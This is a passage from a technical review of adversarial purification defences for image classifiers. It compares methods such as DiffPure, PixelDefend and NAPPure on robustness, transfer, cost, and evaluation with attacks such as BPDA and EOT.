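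DiffPure's advantage under other norms held up better. Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure for 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. They tested the L-infinity and L2 norms as well as L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. They compared DiffPure with four classifiers that were adversarially trained only on L-infinity examples, and used AutoAttack to attack those classifiers.

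| CIFAR-10 attack | Four adversarially trained classifiers | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 64–71% | 42.2% |
| L2, 1 | 28–32% | 60.8% |
| L1, 12 | 8–12% | 44.3% |

This is better evidence for DiffPure than the 2022 experiment because the attack was much stronger. DiffPure did clearly worse than adversarial training on the norm the classifiers were trained against, but clearly better on the other two. Li and colleagues' ADBM did slightly better still, with 63.3% under L2 and 49.6% under L1, although it was trained only on L-infinity perturbations.

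The size of the attack matters as well as the norm. One of the four classifiers appears to be one that Chen and colleagues tested with an L2 budget of 0.5. It kept 69.7% accuracy at that budget, compared with 29.0% at a budget of 1. L-infinity training thus gave it considerable protection against small L2 attacks, so the description "poor generalisation to unseen attacks" is incomplete without a budget.

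DiffPure's results also vary with the classification task. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that, at the same budgets, DiffPure's accuracy is 27.5% under L2 and 13.5% under L1 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of ten.

### Blur, patches and distortion

L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks all add a limited amount to the colour values of an image. An attacker could also blur a traffic sign with a transparent film or stick a printed patch on it. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers on 32 × 32 images against three attacks that are not additive. In one, the attacker chose the weights of a 5 × 5 blur. In another, the attacker chose the contents of a 7 × 7 patch in the middle of the image, and in the third, the attacker shifted pixels to distort shapes. The paper also tested an additive attack, with a budget of 24/255 on traffic signs.

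The table gives robust accuracy on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 types of traffic sign. Adversarial training had an advantage in each column because the same kind of attack was used for training and testing.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
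| Likelihood maximisation | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% |
| NAPPure | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |

Likelihood maximisation was the better of the two standard purifiers on additive attacks, but it did nothing against patches and made blurred signs slightly harder to classify. DiffPure helped a good deal with patches but very little with blurred signs. On CIFAR-10, however, it raised accuracy on blurred images from 9.6% to 59.4%. Nan and colleagues suggest that traffic signs suffer more because recognising them depends on clear boundaries. Distortion was a problem on both datasets, and on ImageNet, accuracy with DiffPure under distortion was only 7.8%.

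The absolute figures are probably too high. Nan and colleagues report 79.1% for DiffPure under additive attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues found between 40% and 46%. Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, which may explain some of the gap, but a weaker attack is the more likely reason for most of it. If so, a stronger attack would probably also lower the figures for blur, patches and distortion, including NAPPure's.

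The results for likelihood maximisation also show that a claim about "distortion" means little without a stated attack strength. The method kept 87.5% accuracy under StAdv in Chen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, but Nan and colleagues' distortion attack reduced its accuracy to 13.1%. Both attacks move pixels, but they use different limits and search methods, and Chen and colleagues used only an approximate gradient for the purifier.

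Any altered image can be described as the original plus a difference, but according to Nan and colleagues, these attacks are hard to defend against because that difference is too large. Shifting a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some colour values by 255 levels, even though a person sees almost the same picture. A 7 × 7 patch can completely change 147 of an image's 3,072 colour values, which gives an L2 distance of up to 12, whereas an additive attack of 8/255 cannot exceed 1.7. A purifier that could reverse such large changes could also turn the image into any of many images from other classes.

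### NAPPure's remedy

NAPPure narrows the search by using knowledge of how the attacker altered the image. Suppose the input is xₐ = τ(x, v), where the defender knows the kind of transformation τ but not the original image x or the parameters v. For a distortion attack, v would record how far each pixel moved. NAPPure looks for the x and v that minimise

E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁ · R(v) + λ₂ · ‖xₐ − τ(x, v)‖².

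D is a diffusion model's denoiser, and n is random noise scaled by σ. The term containing D is small if the denoiser recovers x after noise is added, which suggests that x is a probable image. R(v) penalises strong transformations, and the last part requires the transformed x to match the input. The search starts with the attacked image and no transformation, then adjusts x and v in turn, usually for 500 steps. The classifier receives the final x.

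If τ only adds v to the image and every v is equally acceptable, then for any x some v reproduces the input exactly. The method then depends only on the probability of x, so it becomes likelihood maximisation. Nan and colleagues conclude from this that existing purifiers are inherently designed for additive perturbations. Their derivation covers only likelihood maximisation, though the experiments suggest the same for DiffPure.

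NAPPure extends purification to more kinds of attack by requiring the defender to know more about the attack. The defender has to specify τ. Nan and colleagues also chose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each experiment, taking the pair with the highest accuracy on adversarial examples from a validation set. Accuracy on distorted traffic signs ranged from 4% to 57% across the pairs they tried. Doubling the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy on images with patches from 74.2% to 60.7%.

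They also built NAPPure-joint, which covers all four kinds of attack. It chains the four transformations and gives each an adjustable weight, so that the search can turn off those that don't fit. On traffic signs its average robust accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 47.6% for DiffPure and 73.9% for versions matched to the kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 59.7% and DiffPure 57.8%, a difference too small to show which is better on 512 images. Someone using NAPPure-joint doesn't need to know which of the four kinds of attack to expect, but its design offers no particular protection against other kinds.

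### What each purifier assumes

Every purifier in the table below except the basic NAPPure can work without information about which attack produced an image, but all of them depend on the perturbation having certain properties.

| Purifier | What has to be true of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Colour reduction | It rarely moves a value across a rounding boundary. |
| Median filter | It changes isolated pixels, leaving most of their neighbours intact. |
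| JPEG compression | It consists mainly of fine patterns that the compression discards. |
| PixelDefend | It changes no value by more than ε_defend, and it makes the image less probable. |
| Defense-GAN | It leaves the image closest to a generated image of the right class. |
| DiffPure | The noise at t* hides it without also hiding what the image shows. |
| NAPPure | It comes from a transformation, or a set of transformations, that the defender has specified. |

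DiffPure's assumption is the least specific, which may be why it works against attacks under several norms and some patch attacks. The assumption doesn't always hold, even for additive attacks. Li and colleagues point out that clean and attacked images often remain noticeably different after the forward step.

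## One purifier for many classifiers: what transfers and what it costs

The assumptions in that table are about the perturbation, but a purifier also has to produce images that the classifier behind it can recognise. Calling a purifier model-agnostic can mean different things. The weakest meaning is *fixed weights*, where adding the purifier does not change the classifier. *Independence* is stricter, and means that nobody used a classifier to build the purifier. *Transfer* means that the finished purifier also protects classifiers its designers never used. Unlike the first two, which describe the design, transfer is a claim about results and needs experimental evidence.

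All the purifiers in this section leave the classifier's weights fixed. PixelDefend and DiffPure are also nearly independent of the classifier, because their generative models were trained on images alone. However, each has one setting, ε_defend in PixelDefend and t* in DiffPure, that was chosen partly by looking at classifier accuracy.

### Purifiers that consult the classifier

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), from 2018, was trained using one particular classifier. The denoiser learned to clean attacked images so that this classifier responded as it had to the original, unattacked images. The paper reported that the same denoiser, with its weights fixed, also protected other classifiers.

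*AMRM-Pure* describes a newer purifier that comes in both kinds. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Even small perturbations make these reconstructions much worse, so the purifier adjusts the input step by step to reduce the reconstruction error. This basic version needs no classifier. The designers made the fine-tuned version by training the network further with a classification loss, using the CIFAR-10 classifier WideResNet-28-10. They also built both versions with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that learns from partly hidden images.

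Other purifiers consult the classifier every time they clean an image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, introduced one called COUP. It skips DiffPure's forward step and denoises the attacked image directly, replacing the score s(x, t) with

s(x, t) + λ · ∇ₓ log maxᵧ p̂(y | x).

Here p̂(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label y. The added term moves the image towards whichever label the classifier currently favours, and λ sets how strongly.

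Zhang and colleagues added this term because a probable image can still be ambiguous. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs overlap so much that the most probable images lie between the two. A purifier that only raises probability will push a picture of a cat towards that region, where a little random noise can turn it into a dog. Guidance from the classifier keeps the image away from the boundary. However, if the attack has succeeded, the classifier initially favours the wrong label, and the guidance reinforces that label until denoising changes the classifier's prediction.

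COUP's own paper reports 73.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget. *AMRM-Pure* lists only 41.7% for COUP under the stronger attack that Li and colleagues used on DiffPure. DiffPure kept 42.2% under that attack, but with a larger classifier.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, dispense with the generative model and use the classifier to do all the purification. ZeroPur has two stages:

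1. Blur the image slightly and compute the classifier's internal features for both versions. Change the image a little so that its features become more like those of the blurred copy, then repeat, for ten steps in all.
2. Go back to the input and take 50 steps that push its features further in the direction found in the first stage. A penalty discourages large changes to the features, to protect clean images.

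This requires no training, but the settings have to be chosen for each classifier. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 10 for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a WideResNet-28-10. The strength of the blur can matter even more. With a strong Gaussian blur (σ = 1.8), clean accuracy was 92.4% for the ResNet-18 and 36.0% for the WideResNet. With a weaker one (σ = 1.2), both classifiers stayed above 91%.

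| Purifier | Role of a classifier in its design | Needs the classifier for each image |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, DiffPure | Helps to choose a setting | No |
| HGD, fine-tuned AMRM-Pure | Supplies part of the training signal | No |
| COUP | Helps to choose λ | Yes |
| ZeroPur | Helps to choose several settings | Yes |

COUP and ZeroPur need gradients from inside the classifier (last column), so a company cannot use them if it rents its classifier from a provider that returns only labels or scores.

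### How well protection transfers

Song and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ResNet and an older design called VGG, without modifying it for either. The table gives accuracy under the strongest classifier-only attack they tried.

| Attack budget | ResNet alone | ResNet with PixelDefend | VGG alone | VGG with PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 7% | 71% | 37% | 80% |
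| 8 levels | 0% | 46% | 0% | 61% |
| 16 levels | 0% | 24% | 0% | 48% |

The purifier helped both classifiers a great deal, so protection transferred in this setting, though not equally. At 16 levels, accuracy with the VGG was twice as high as with the ResNet.

*AMRM-Pure* tests transfer under harder conditions, using end-to-end attacks. It puts purifiers fine-tuned with WideResNet-28-10 in front of a ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, a larger network of the same family as the original. Each cell below gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, first under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and then under L2 attacks with a budget of 1.

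| Purifier | WideResNet-28-10 (used in fine-tuning) | WideResNet-70-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | not fine-tuned | 42.2% / 60.8% | 38.0% / 54.7% |
| Fine-tuned, masked autoencoder | 45.2% / 60.7% | 44.3% / 62.4% | 43.7% / 60.1% |
| Fine-tuned, MaskDiT | 62.1% / 73.6% | 58.4% / 68.6% | 54.2% / 67.2% |

The autoencoder version lost almost nothing when used with a new classifier. The MaskDiT version lost between four and eight points but still beat DiffPure by a wide margin. A purifier trained using one classifier can evidently work with others.

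Under L-infinity attacks, about half the gain from fine-tuning transferred to a larger classifier. With WideResNet-70-16, the MaskDiT purifier had a robust accuracy of 52.1% without fine-tuning, 58.4% when fine-tuned with the smaller classifier, and 63.9% when fine-tuned, apparently, with WideResNet-70-16 itself. The L2 figures are too inconsistent for the same calculation, because the paper's tables give 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5% for what looks like the same purifier, classifier and attack.

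An independent purifier can also transfer badly. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the basic autoencoder version's robust accuracy fell from 27.6% with WideResNet-28-10 to 17.1% with the larger WideResNet-70-16 under L-infinity attacks, and from 55.3% to 32.8% under L2 attacks. *AMRM-Pure* says the larger classifier gives better results, which is true on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN. Clean accuracy was about 95% with both classifiers, so testing only on unattacked images would not have revealed the drop.

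### When the purifier and the classifier disagree

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that diffusion purifiers damage classifiers in another way that clean accuracy can hide. People usually train classifiers on images with shifted colours, rotations or other deliberate alterations, so that the classifiers learn to recognise unusual examples. They mostly avoid such alterations when training diffusion models, which are meant to generate natural images. A classifier may therefore recognise a green cat, while the diffusion model gives the image a low probability and changes it to look more like the cats it was trained on. The classifier may then no longer recognise the result as a cat.

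This follows from Nie and colleagues' first theorem, which applies to any unusual image, not just attacked ones. Adding noise also brings legitimate photographs in odd colours closer to the training distribution. The purifier cannot distinguish attacks from other departures from the training data.

Clean accuracy usually doesn't reveal the problem because researchers measure it on test images from the same dataset used to train the purifier and the classifier. In those images, features that are normal for one model are largely normal for the other. Researchers also choose settings such as t* based on accuracy on similar data, which further hides the damage.

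To expose it, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colours of 20 target images. They compared three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, with their own purifier, MAEP, a masked autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into the originals. The diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured photographs as MAEP. Recolouring probably makes the photographs harder to classify even without a purifier, so the difference between purifiers is more informative than the size of either loss.

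The diffusion purifiers also changed ordinary photographs more. Chen and Lu measured how closely each purified image matched its unattacked original. DiffPure scored 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 14 colour levels, compared with about 5 for MAEP. The usual ImageNet attack can change each value by at most 4. DiffPure's changes are much less harmful than an attacker's because they aren't chosen to mislead the classifier, but they leave it less of the original image to use.

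Liu and colleagues found that how well a purifier protects a classifier depends partly on how the classifier was trained. They trained one ResNet-18 with ordinary cropping and flipping, and another with strong colour changes as well. When AutoAttack targeted only the classifier, robust accuracy with the ZeroPur purifier was 69.6% for the first classifier and 83.8% for the second. Under an attack that roughly accounted for the purifier, the figures were about 40% and 70%. They attribute the second classifier's advantage to its greater tolerance of blurred images, which ZeroPur uses to guide purification.

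### Dependence on the data

PixelDefend and DiffPure don't need a classifier, but they do need a good generative model of the images they will clean. Good diffusion models exist for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but an organisation with a few thousand scans of a rare disease may have enough images to adapt an existing classifier and too few to train a generative model. Chen and Lu also object that training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, especially for small or diverse datasets.

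They also tested whether a purifier can use a model trained on another dataset. DISCO, the third purifier in the table, learns to turn attacked images into clean ones, as MAEP does. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under a classifier-only AutoAttack of 8/255.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, own model | CIFAR-10, model from CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, own model | CIFAR-100, model from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
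| DiffPure | 89.6% / 89.5% | 94.5% / 69.0% | 62.0% / 61.2% | 81.0% / 40.0% |
| MAEP | 92.3% / 88.7% | 91.6% / 84.7% | 73.7% / 76.2% | 75.4% / 68.8% |
| DISCO | 89.3% / 85.3% | 89.8% / 87.4% | 69.8% / 76.9% | 72.5% / 69.2% |

With a borrowed model, DiffPure lost about 20 points of robust accuracy on each dataset, while the other two lost at most eight. DiffPure's clean accuracy rose almost to the level of the undefended classifiers (94.8% and 81.7%), which is harder to explain. The borrowed model seems to have barely changed the images, since pulling unfamiliar images towards its own training data should have lowered clean accuracy. All four of DiffPure's borrowed-model figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a small sample.

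The CIFAR-100 columns show that these attacks are a weak test of robustness. With their own models, MAEP and DISCO did better on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker who knew the whole system could always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy. Chen and Lu suggest that both purifiers mainly learn to map attacked images to clean ones. Given a clean image, such a purifier may subtract a perturbation that isn't there.

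MAEP's results on ImageNet are better evidence that some purifiers can transfer between datasets. With a ResNet-50 and attacks of 4/255, MAEP trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 images gave 77.8% clean accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.0% and 73.9% when trained on ImageNet itself. It probably transfers well because it learns what small perturbations look like, which varies less between datasets than what the images show. However, MAEP needs attacked images for training, so it depends more on the attack.

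### The cost in clean accuracy

PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven points for both the VGG (from 89% to 82%) and the ResNet. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. The table gives Chen and Lu's figures for WideResNet-28-10 on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
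| DiffPure | 88–90% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| DISCO | 89.3% | 69.8% | 77.5% |
| MAEP | 92.3% | 73.7% | 78.0% |

DiffPure cost five to seven points on CIFAR-10 but almost 20 on CIFAR-100, probably because telling 100 classes apart depends on details that denoising removes. (The loss on ImageNet is less certain. Chen and Lu took DiffPure's figure from earlier work, which may have used a weaker ResNet-50.)

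Purifiers that use the classifier also reduce clean accuracy. ZeroPur lowered the ordinary ResNet-18's by only half a point on CIFAR-10, but from 71.6% to 52.5% on CIFAR-100. COUP's guidance is supposed to preserve the information the classifier needs, and *AMRM-Pure* lists its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 65.7%, compared with 45.2% for DiffPure. But that DiffPure figure is 17 points below the one Chen and Lu found, so much of COUP's apparent advantage may come from a poor baseline.

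### The cost in time

PixelDefend is slow because it chooses colour values one at a time. Even with a faster algorithm that reuses earlier calculations, it processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics card. At that rate, purifying the 10,000 test images would take about 46 minutes.

Diffusion purifiers handle all the pixels at once but need many denoising steps. *AMRM-Pure* reports run times with a batch size of 32. The table shows these as images per second, assuming each time covers a full batch. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

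| Purifier | Images | Graphics card | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | TITAN Xp | 3.6 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | A40 | 2.6 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | A40 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | CIFAR-10 | A40 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | ImageNet | A40 | 0.5 |
| ZeroPur with ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | RTX A6000 | 29.8 |
| ZeroPur with WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | RTX A6000 | 4.0 |
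| ZeroPur with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | RTX A6000 | 2.0 |

ZeroPur's speed depends on the classifier because every purification step runs the classifier and computes its gradients. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet made purification more than seven times slower. A purifier that runs independently of the classifier takes the same time whichever classifier follows it.

Cars, drones and robots have less computing power and need answers sooner. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) reports that diffusion purifiers take hundreds of milliseconds per image on a typical mobile device. Its own purifier replaces the long chain of denoising steps with a single pass through a generator. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board for such machines, the paper reports delays as short as a tenth of those of diffusion purifiers and half those of purifiers based on generators like Defense-GAN's.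 That would bring the delay down to tens of milliseconds.

They justify this effort partly by the amount of computation needed to retrain large models. Adversarial training requires extra computation for each classifier, but the finished classifier runs as fast as before. A purifier may need no new training if a suitable generative model already exists, but it adds computation for every image. Which approach uses less computation overall depends on how many images the system handles.

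A service that classified a million ImageNet photographs a day would need about 30 A40 cards running around the clock for DiffPure alone. At that volume, retraining could soon be cheaper. A purifier makes more economic sense when a system handles few images or uses the same purifier for many classifiers.

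## Attacks on the purifier and the classifier together

A classifier-only attack tests the purifier on an altered image chosen to fool the classifier alone. Even if the purifier works on that image, the perturbation budget allows a vast number of others, and an end-to-end attack searches them for an x′ where the classifier's output on the purified image, f(g(x′)), is wrong.

Rounding to 4-bit colour removes a change in a pixel's value from 120 to 127, because both round to 119, but a change from 120 to 128 survives, because 128 rounds to 136. An attack on the classifier alone crosses the boundary between 127 and 128 only by accident, while an attacker who knows about the rounding can cross it wherever that helps.

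To search efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss through both parts of the system. Writing z = g(x) for the purified image, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y).

The last factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image. J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how much each purified colour value changes when each input value changes. Many purifiers have Jacobians that are useless, random or computationally demanding, and their designers have often mistaken this for robustness.

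### Why PixelDefend looked hard to attack

Song and colleagues considered end-to-end attacks on PixelDefend and gave three reasons for thinking them difficult:

- **Vanishing gradients.** PixelDefend chooses 3,072 colour values in sequence, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. A gradient through this chain is a product of thousands of factors. If each factor shrank it by just 1%, less than a ten-trillionth would remain.
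- **A rugged likelihood surface.** Following the gradient of the PixelCNN's probability function had already failed when they tried it for purification.
- **Separately trained parts.** They trained the PixelCNN and the classifier independently, so an attacker has to deal with two unrelated networks at once.

Vanishing gradients are a real obstacle to only one way of computing the attack. The attacker needs only an input that PixelDefend turns into an image the classifier gets wrong, not a probable image, so the rugged surface matters less than it seems. An attacker who has both networks can apply the chain rule through them even though they were trained separately.

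Athalye and colleagues note that the PixelDefend paper also cited the amount of computation needed as an obstacle to attacking the defence. At the speed Song and colleagues reported, a 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take a million purifications, or a little over three days on one graphics card, which is slow but feasible. In any case, Athalye and colleagues argue, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

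### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design deprives an attacker of useful gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Shattered gradients* don't exist or are wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation such as rounding.
- *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
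- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence runs many steps in sequence, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

A defence with obfuscated gradients can still have many adversarial examples within the budget that the attack fails to find. Signs of this include one-step attacks beating iterative ones, black-box attacks beating attacks that use the defence's own gradients, and random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class.

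### BPDA: a substitute for the purifier's gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is Athalye and colleagues' answer to shattered gradients. In its simplest form, it uses the fact that most purifiers return something close to their input. If g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. J_g then drops out of the chain rule:

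∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies it to the unpurified one. A PGD step becomes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇_z L(θ, z, y)) ), with z = g(xₜ).

Suppose an attack starts from the earlier value of 120, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD through the purifier never changes the input. BPDA computes the gradient at the rounded value, 119, and treats the slope of rounding as 1, which is its average over a longer distance. If the loss rises with the rounded value, the attack moves the input to 122, 124 and 126 without changing the purifier's output. The fourth step reaches 128, and the output jumps to 136.

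The general form of BPDA doesn't require g(x) ≈ x. The attacker picks a smooth function that behaves similarly to the component that is hard to differentiate. The attack uses this substitute only to compute gradients and keeps the real component in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. This makes sense, because replacing a purifier with the identity in both directions removes it from the calculation, so the attack targets only the classifier.

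### EOT: averaging over random choices

If a purifier t makes random choices, one gradient shows how to fool only one set of choices. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) targets the average output instead:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)).

The first step holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The second estimates that average from K random draws. With 20 draws, the random error is about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) smaller than with one, but each attack step takes 20 times as much computation.

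Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack a 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues, which randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph before classification. Xie and colleagues had called an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.031, EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong in all ten random draws.

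EOT and BPDA can also be used together. In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed five input transformations for ImageNet, the best of which kept over 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping and rescaling, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both against two methods that use random choices to rebuild parts of the image. Their attacks reduced accuracy with the strongest transformation to 0% at the smallest L2 budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

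### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN under attack

PixelDefend makes no random choices, so BPDA with the identity function was enough to attack it. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (8 levels), Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary ResNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%, using 100 to 10,000 steps depending on the attack. Adversarial training did not fix the purifier's weakness, as the next section discusses.

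The comparison is inexact because Athalye and colleagues used a different classifier, with 95% clean accuracy instead of 92%, and replaced the PixelCNN with a newer version, PixelCNN++, for which a trained model was available. Neither change is likely to explain a drop of 37 points. The prediction that the purifier's long chain of choices would protect it was also wrong, since BPDA never computes a gradient through that chain.

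The result on Defense-GAN is less decisive. Samangouei and colleagues had attacked it by computing gradients through every step of the search for the closest generated image. Their attack had no limit on the L2 distance, but fooled the most vulnerable of their systems on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that the gradients were unreliable.

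They first attacked an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated image. Such a purifier leaves any image that the generator can produce unchanged, so the attacker can search among generated images and ignore the purifier:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

The first term keeps the generated image close to x, and the second makes the classifier mislabel it. On MNIST, with 50,000 steps per image, the attack succeeded every time. The average distortion was about one and a half times that needed to fool the classifier without a purifier.

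These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and often settles on a different image even when the input is already a generated one. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real system and reduced its accuracy to 55%, with a normalised L2 distortion of at most 0.0051. Defense-GAN apparently kept this accuracy because its search made mistakes. A better search would bring it closer to the idealised version, which had no robustness.

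### Gradients through a diffusion purifier

Each denoising step in DiffPure is a smooth calculation, so an attacker can in principle compute the exact Jacobian and has no need for BPDA. The difficulty is memory. The gradient passes backwards through the purifier one step at a time:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ.

Here xₜ is the image with t denoising steps still to go. Computing the last factor requires the diffusion network's internal values from that step, and standard software stores them for every step until the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs its network 100 times per image, so storing these values takes about 100 times as much memory as it would for a single step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also point out that direct backpropagation takes a lot of memory.

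Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the *adjoint method*, which treats purification as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the same path. The method reconstructs the path as it goes instead of storing it. However, the real purifier takes a limited number of discrete steps, so the reconstructed path and the gradient are only approximate.

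Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used *gradient checkpointing*, which gives exact gradients:

1. Run the purifier forwards. After each step, save the image and the random noise that went into it, but none of the network's internal values.
2. Start with the final denoising step. Recompute it from the saved image and noise, this time keeping the internal values, and use them to pass the gradient back across the step.
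3. Discard the internal values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the saved images and noise take up only a few megabytes, but checkpointing takes longer because the computer performs every step twice. Du and colleagues compared it with standard backpropagation on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps. For a single CIFAR-10 image, standard backpropagation ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte card beyond 150 steps, while memory use with checkpointing stayed constant.

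They also tested the adjoint method on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 EOT draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.7%, so the approximate gradients were almost useless for the attack. The adjoint attack was also slower, taking 23 minutes per image compared with 18 for the attack with exact gradients.

Lee and Kim proposed the *surrogate process*, an alternative that takes less computation. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), it removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the attacker can backpropagate through all of them. The gradients differ slightly from the exact ones, but Lee and Kim still concluded that surrogate gradients were the greater threat.

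Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that exact gradients made the stronger attack. On the same 510 images, DiffPure kept 50.6% accuracy against the surrogate attack and 41.8% against exact gradients. But the surrogate took only about four minutes per image, so someone with limited computing time could reasonably start with it.

### Measuring a system that gives varying answers

Standard AutoAttack is designed for defences that always give the same image the same scores, so several of its parts work poorly when the purifier is random. A gradient from one draw may point in a poor direction. The automatic step size depends on whether the loss is still rising, and a lucky draw can look like progress. Square Attack keeps a random change if it improves the attack, but with one noisy measurement it will keep some changes that made no difference. These errors weaken the attack and make the defence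 look better. Croce and Hein therefore averaged gradients over 20 computations for such defences, but averaging can't correct gradients that are wrong for reasons other than randomness.

In *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested their own purifier, which uses a robustly trained classifier to steer the denoising, against both AutoAttack and PGD with EOT. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, including those for DiffPure and a guided diffusion purifier that Jinyi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022.

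| Purifier | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | 71.2% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | 78.1% | 64.1% |

Lin and colleagues' own purifier lost 14 points, and the guided one lost 47. They think guidance meant to preserve the input's content can also preserve the perturbation. The guided purifier looked marginally better than DiffPure under AutoAttack but was far worse under PGD with EOT.

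The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. For their own purifier, Lin and colleagues used 70 noising steps in the AutoAttack test and 100 in the other, though the extra noise should have helped against the attack if anything. They followed Lee and Kim's protocol for PGD with EOT but don't state the number of steps or draws. (With the larger WideResNet-70-16, their purifier kept 66.4% under PGD with EOT.)

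Classifiers without random components show no such gap. One adversarially trained classifier (apparently the same one in both tests, judging by its clean accuracy) was 66.1% accurate under AutoAttack and 69.0% accurate under PGD with EOT, so AutoAttack was the stronger attack. Comparing purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack alone therefore favours the purifiers.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. Suppose a system labels an attacked image correctly in 99% of random draws, and the evaluator checks it after each of 100 attack steps. There is a 63% chance of at least one error, even if the attack has no effect. An evaluator who stops at the first error will count the attack as successful.

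This seems to have affected *DiffAttack*, by Kang, Song and Li (2023). It adds a loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from where they should be, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the attacked images and tested them again. Accuracy was 55.5% with one purification per image and 61.6% when they combined the results of 50 purifications.

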